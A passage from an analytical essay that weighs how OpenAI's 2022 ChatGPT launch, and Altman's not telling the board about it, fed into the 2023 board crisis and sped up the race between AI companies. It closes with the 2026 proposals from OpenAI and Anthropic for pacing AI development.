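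Altman has not really denied Toner's claim. He replied to her in a May 2024 interview, quoted in *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, that ChatGPT had been a low-key release, that nobody expected what happened, and that he had "talked a lot with our board about a release plan". He also said that GPT-3.5 was already available and that OpenAI was working out how to release GPT-4 gradually. He did not say that he had told the board about ChatGPT.

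The same post, which checks Toner's claims one by one, accepts that this one is true but questions whether it matters much. Nobody has pointed to a rule or understanding that required Altman to report a release of this size, and the complaint sounds serious mainly because ChatGPT became so popular. This is a fair point, since boards don't normally approve every product and a chief executive has to decide what is worth the board's time.

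An email that came out in the Musk case weakens the defence. In the message, which Willison reprinted, Altman told the board on 1 October 2022 that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 for people to run on their own computers, "before Stability or someone else does". This supports his claim that he discussed releases with the board, but it also shows that he thought the release of a weaker model was worth mentioning. He may have treated the two releases differently because a company can switch off a website but can't take back a model that people have downloaded.

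If by "release plan" Altman meant the earlier plan to release chatbots with GPT-4 in 2023, he dropped it in mid-November without telling the outside directors. They had more reason to want to know about the change than if he had never discussed a plan with them.

The trial added little on this point. Tasha McCauley, another former director, testified that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", but The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports nothing from her about the ChatGPT launch. It reports that Altman blamed his dismissal on miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. Lopatto and Field (2026) quote him as saying "I feel badly for the misunderstandings" with the board, but neither account mentions him discussing who knew about ChatGPT. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that the jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed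 Musk's claims. The case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Altman should have informed the board.

Toner's complaint about ChatGPT is separate from later accusations about safety reviews, which may be more serious but are not about the November 2022 launch. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*. The safety board reviewed models before release and was separate from the board of directors. Musk's lawyer also accused Altman of releasing GPT-4 Turbo, a model from November 2023, without a safety review.

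### The crisis of November 2023

The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, almost a year after the launch, and he returned within days. Hao and Warzel traced the conflict back to ChatGPT. Hao told Hendrix (2023), in *The Saga at OpenAI*, that there had always been drama at the company, but ChatGPT "escalated that drama to a tipping point". In her account, employees who wanted to build products saw its success as proof of how much money the technology could make. Others, who feared that AI might threaten humanity's survival, saw millions of people using it in unexpected and sometimes abusive ways, and took this as proof that OpenAI should slow down. The leadership also split, with Altman and Brockman on one side and Sutskever on the other.

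Brockman disagrees. He told Stratechery in 2026 that he saw no "direct causal link" between ChatGPT's success and the events of 2023, which he blamed on interpersonal tensions that the company had failed to deal with. He conceded that everyone felt the stakes more as the technology progressed. Brockman lost his board seat when Altman was dismissed, and an account based on personal friction is more comfortable for him than one in which the company grew too fast for its safeguards.

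But there is better evidence for Brockman's view than his own word. OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the company's summary of the findings, the dismissal arose from a loss of trust between the old board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The full report is not public, and the directors who summarised it had decided to keep Altman, so one might discount the summary. But Murati, who had no reason to protect him, testified that her issue with Altman was "not about safety" but about his "creating chaos". Hao herself said in the same conversation with Hendrix that nobody outside knew why the board had acted.

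ChatGPT's launch could also have contributed to that loss of trust. Toner testified that the directors acted because of a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight, along with complaints from two of his senior managers. She has used the unannounced launch as an example of that pattern. The launch can't have been decisive, since the directors kept Altman for almost another year, and Toner says the discussions started when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns. So the way Altman launched ChatGPT probably contributed more to his dismissal than the product's success did, but only as one grievance among several.

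## How far the launch caused the race between AI companies

In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, Google's managers reportedly declared an internal "code red". In late January, Microsoft announced it would invest up to $10 billion more in OpenAI. Google announced a chatbot called Bard on 6 February 2023, and Microsoft unveiled one for its search engine, Bing, the next day. (Heaven dates the Bing chatbot to January, slightly too early.) On 24 February, Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models for researchers. Anthropic released Claude on 14 March, the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4, and a week later Google began letting the public use Bard.

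These companies had been working on language models, or paying for them, long before November 2022, and some would have released something that winter anyway. The fact that all this took less than four months therefore doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused it.

### Google

Google had the most to lose. Kahn reported that it earned $120 billion from search in the first nine months of 2022, about 60 percent of its revenue. A program that answered questions directly might take some of that away.

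Google also had its own chatbot. Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, has said it had some safety problems and was not always accurate by the standards of search, according to Hindustan Times' *Google built ChatGPT-style chatbot before OpenAI, didn't release it because* (2026). When an old interview with Dean circulated again in August 2026, Thibault Sottiaux replied that he had been on the team. He said the project, first named LMChat, was essentially ChatGPT a year early, but that Google had been too nervous to release it. He added that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, was not allowed to launch products that might hurt Google's business. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported the exchange in Jay's *赛博义父Tibo爆料：谷歌早一年就做出了ChatGPT，硬是没敢发！* (2026).

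Dean's explanation is kinder to Google than that of Sottiaux, who now leads OpenAI's coding product, Codex. But they agree that Google had built a chatbot and chosen not to release it. Google announced Bard 68 days after ChatGPT came out, with a demonstration in which Bard made a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope. Google had evidently not solved the accuracy problem, but it had become more willing to release a chatbot that made mistakes. This is the clearest sign that ChatGPT changed what a rival did.

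Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in a biography that OpenAI had done nothing groundbreaking, according to Jay. In his view, many people already understood how powerful language models were, and Altman was simply bold enough to release one without considering safety. The claim about safety goes too far, because OpenAI did test ChatGPT before the launch, though not very thoroughly.

### Microsoft and Meta

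Microsoft backed OpenAI well before ChatGPT. It began working with OpenAI in 2016 and announced a $1 billion investment in 2019. Kahn reported that it later added $2 billion without telling the public. OpenAI was already raising money when ChatGPT came out, so the launch can't have been the original reason for Microsoft's new investment, although it may have made the deal easier to justify.

The Bing chatbot did not depend on ChatGPT either, since it ran on an early version of GPT-4. Microsoft had a strong reason to build it, because Google had more than 90 percent of the search market and Bing about 3 percent. If Google's search revenue in 2022 was around $160 billion, each percentage point of the market was worth nearly $1.8 billion a year. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in February 2023 that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google dance. So Google was responding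 to a deliberate attack on its main business as well as to ChatGPT's popularity.

Meta's position was different because it had already released chatbots that the public disliked. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, said in January 2023 that ChatGPT was not particularly innovative. Meta had probably started LLaMA before ChatGPT appeared, since a project of that size takes months. Three days after LLaMA's release, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced a new product group for generative AI, which looks more like a reaction to ChatGPT.

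### Anthropic's unreleased Claude

Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but did not release it. On a podcast in February 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI to co-found the company, said Anthropic was "worried that it would kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. After another company released a chatbot, Anthropic decided that the arms race had begun anyway and that it could release its own. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he called the decision to wait "very commercially expensive" because Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI. He thought "the world gained a few months" from it.

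The dates fit that estimate. If Claude was ready in July or August, Anthropic held it back for three or four months before ChatGPT came out and for three and a half months after. The motive is less certain. Anthropic sells itself as the careful AI company, so a story about an expensive act of restraint is good for its reputation, and a small company may have had other reasons to wait, such as a shortage of computing power. Still, others were already giving the same explanation by 2023, when Anthropic was much less important.

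Holding Claude back may also have failed to prevent the race. If the rumour about Anthropic hurried OpenAI, Claude put pressure on a competitor even though the public could not use it. Anthropic could have avoided this only by keeping Claude secret or by convincing OpenAI that Claude would not be released soon.

### The paper by an OpenAI director

While still on OpenAI's board, Toner wrote a paper with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels that compared the two companies' choices. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published it in October 2023. *Decoding Intentions* examines how outsiders can tell whether governments and companies mean what they say about AI. It recommends looking for "costly signals", which are statements or actions that the sender can't back down from without losing money, reputation or political support. For example, a company's claim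 to care about safety is more believable if the company gives up revenue to be careful.

The paper used OpenAI and Anthropic as examples. It discussed the system card that OpenAI published with GPT-4, but gave Anthropic more credit for delaying Claude until another company had released something similar. It argued that the delay showed Anthropic wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release "appeared to spur". Orland (2023) quotes another passage, according to which Anthropic had decided "not to productize its technology" to avoid stoking excitement about AI.

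Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude is a flawed example of a costly signal, because a signal has to reach somebody and few people outside the industry had heard of Claude in 2022. OpenAI may have thought the opposite, that Anthropic was about to release a chatbot. We can infer more about Anthropic's intentions from the delay in hindsight than a rival could have at the time.

In an email seen by the New York Times and described by Futurism, Altman complained that the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating a leak of users' data. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. That is a reasonable concern, since directors usually raise their criticisms in private. But in the lines Futurism quotes, he objects to the damage the paper might do and doesn't argue that it was wrong about ChatGPT. Toner later alleged that he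 lied to other directors to try to get her off the board, according to Fortune (2024).

### If OpenAI had waited

People who blame ChatGPT for the race could mean that it started the competition, made it come sooner, or turned it towards consumer chatbots, and each claim needs different evidence.

The competition to build powerful AI began before ChatGPT, and OpenAI itself came out of it. Kahn describes a dinner in July 2015 at which Altman, Musk, Brockman and others discussed founding a laboratory because they feared that Google, which had bought DeepMind, would monopolise the technology. A few years later, Altman and his colleagues concluded that they could not compete with Google and Meta as a nonprofit. Nadella was keen to work with OpenAI partly because people thought Microsoft was behind in AI. Even Heaven, who credits ChatGPT with setting off a gold rush around language models, calls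 that rush "yet another" one.

The case that ChatGPT made the competition come sooner is much stronger. Google's emergency measures followed within weeks, and Anthropic says it was waiting for somebody else to go first. Neither company had reacted this way when OpenAI put similar models on its API, so it took a product that millions of people wanted to use, not just the technology, to make them respond.

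OpenAI already planned to release GPT-4 with chatbots early in 2023, and GPT-4 came out 104 days after ChatGPT. If OpenAI had waited until then to release a chatbot, and Google had again taken 68 days to respond, Google would have announced Bard around 21 May instead of 6 February. On this rough estimate, the launch brought the race forward by three or four months, which is close to the "few months" that Amodei thinks the world gained when Anthropic waited.

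The estimate could be too low or too high. OpenAI might have released GPT-4 later without the practice that ChatGPT gave it, in which case the launch brought the race forward by more than estimated. The effect was smaller if another company would have released a popular chatbot before March, though the two most likely candidates, Google and Anthropic, were both holding back. It was also smaller if GPT-4, a much better model, would have frightened rivals into responding faster than they did to ChatGPT. None of these possibilities makes it likely that the launch brought the race forward by years.

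ChatGPT probably made all later progress faster by bringing in money and talent, but a popular chatbot built on GPT-4 would have attracted the same investors a few months later. Anyone who argues that the launch changed more than the timing of the race would have to explain why the later product would have been less exciting.

ChatGPT also changed what the companies were competing for. OpenAI had earned little from selling its models to developers. According to the documents Kahn saw, it forecast revenue of $200 million for 2023 and more than $1 billion for 2024, with ChatGPT drawing in customers. Google had judged its own chatbot by whether it was better than search, and by that test it wasn't worth releasing. The public liked a chatbot that was often worse than search at facts but could write an essay or fix code.

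This change might have happened in March too, although the assistant that OpenAI planned to release with GPT-4 might not have been free. The companies competed mainly over consumer chatbots for only a few years, then found other markets to compete for. By August 2026, Jay was describing coding as the field in which Google had fallen behind and was losing prominent researchers.

### Time to adapt

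OpenAI has a defence of early release that does not depend on whether it caused a race. In January 2023, Altman told StrictlyVC that the responsible way to introduce AI was gradually, so that people, institutions and policymakers could get used to it before it became very powerful. Agarwal made a related point to Heaven when she said the stakes were higher than six months earlier but "still lower than where they might be a year from now". If people are going to make mistakes with AI, it is better that they make them with a weak model. Altman was still saying "Society and the model will evolve together" in an August 2026 interview reported in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026), though there he was mainly arguing that a few people should not control AI.

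The critics answer that the release used up time that safety researchers needed. Amodei gave this concern as his reason for withholding Claude, and *Decoding Intentions* made a similar complaint about cutting corners.

Both sides are talking about time, so it helps to separate two intervals. Suppose that an early release lets the public meet AI x months sooner, but the resulting competition makes some much more powerful system arrive y months sooner. Then

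change in time for the public to adapt = x − y

change in time for other safety work = −y

If x is four months and y is one, the public gains three months to adapt and safety researchers lose one. That might be a good trade, especially since researchers also learn from seeing how people use the model. If x and y are both four months, the public gains no extra time to adapt, because everything happens four months earlier, and researchers lose four months.

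OpenAI's defence therefore works only if the launch moved public awareness forward by more than it moved the technology forward. This is possible, because schools and governments could start responding to ChatGPT at once, while training a stronger model still took months and required chips that were hard to get. But nobody has measured how far the launch moved the technology forward, and the people who would know most about it work for the companies that were competing. The defence also assumes that society uses the extra time. A school that learns about ChatGPT in December rather than March gains little if it does not change its homework until the following autumn.

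As a compromise, OpenAI could have limited sign-ups at first. This would have given Google less reason to panic, but it would also have done less to prepare society.

### The fourth anniversary

On 30 November 2026, four years after the launch, Altman called the original ChatGPT a "bumbling preview" and said he had more reservations about the future than before. The same day, he and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which asks AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI can surpass people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

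The essay still praises competition, which it says "drives progress, gives people choice" and helps prevent a concentration of power, but it admits that competition can put cautious companies at a disadvantage. Kanchwala reports that OpenAI often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, and that it wants shared standards to prevent this disadvantage. OpenAI gave its own pause in training that September as an example, saying it had come "at a real competitive cost". Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to one that didn't.

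A few hours earlier, Amodei had published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed laws that would include a "speed limit" on using AI to improve AI. He wrote that competition really was driving "a race to the bottom", and that Anthropic could influence other companies more if it was ahead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". This admission is more direct than OpenAI's because it applies to his own company's success.

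Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to help improve later ones. Anthropic had already delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). The law Amodei proposes would require a wait of 60 to 90 days (Parekh, 2026, *AI*), more than four times as long as Anthropic is willing to wait on its own. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) argues that Anthropic's slowdown is hopelessly inadequate. He compares it to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 instead of stopping.

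In 2022, Anthropic held back for several months while OpenAI went ahead, and by Amodei's account this hurt it badly. Both companies now say they need common rules because a company that shows restraint alone puts itself at a disadvantage. That supports the critics' view of how a release can put pressure on rivals, but it is not an admission that releasing ChatGPT was a mistake. Altman's word "bumbling" describes how well the program worked, not how it affected Google or Anthropic, and a company can believe that the industry needs limits in 2026 without regretting releasing a much weaker chatbot in 2022.
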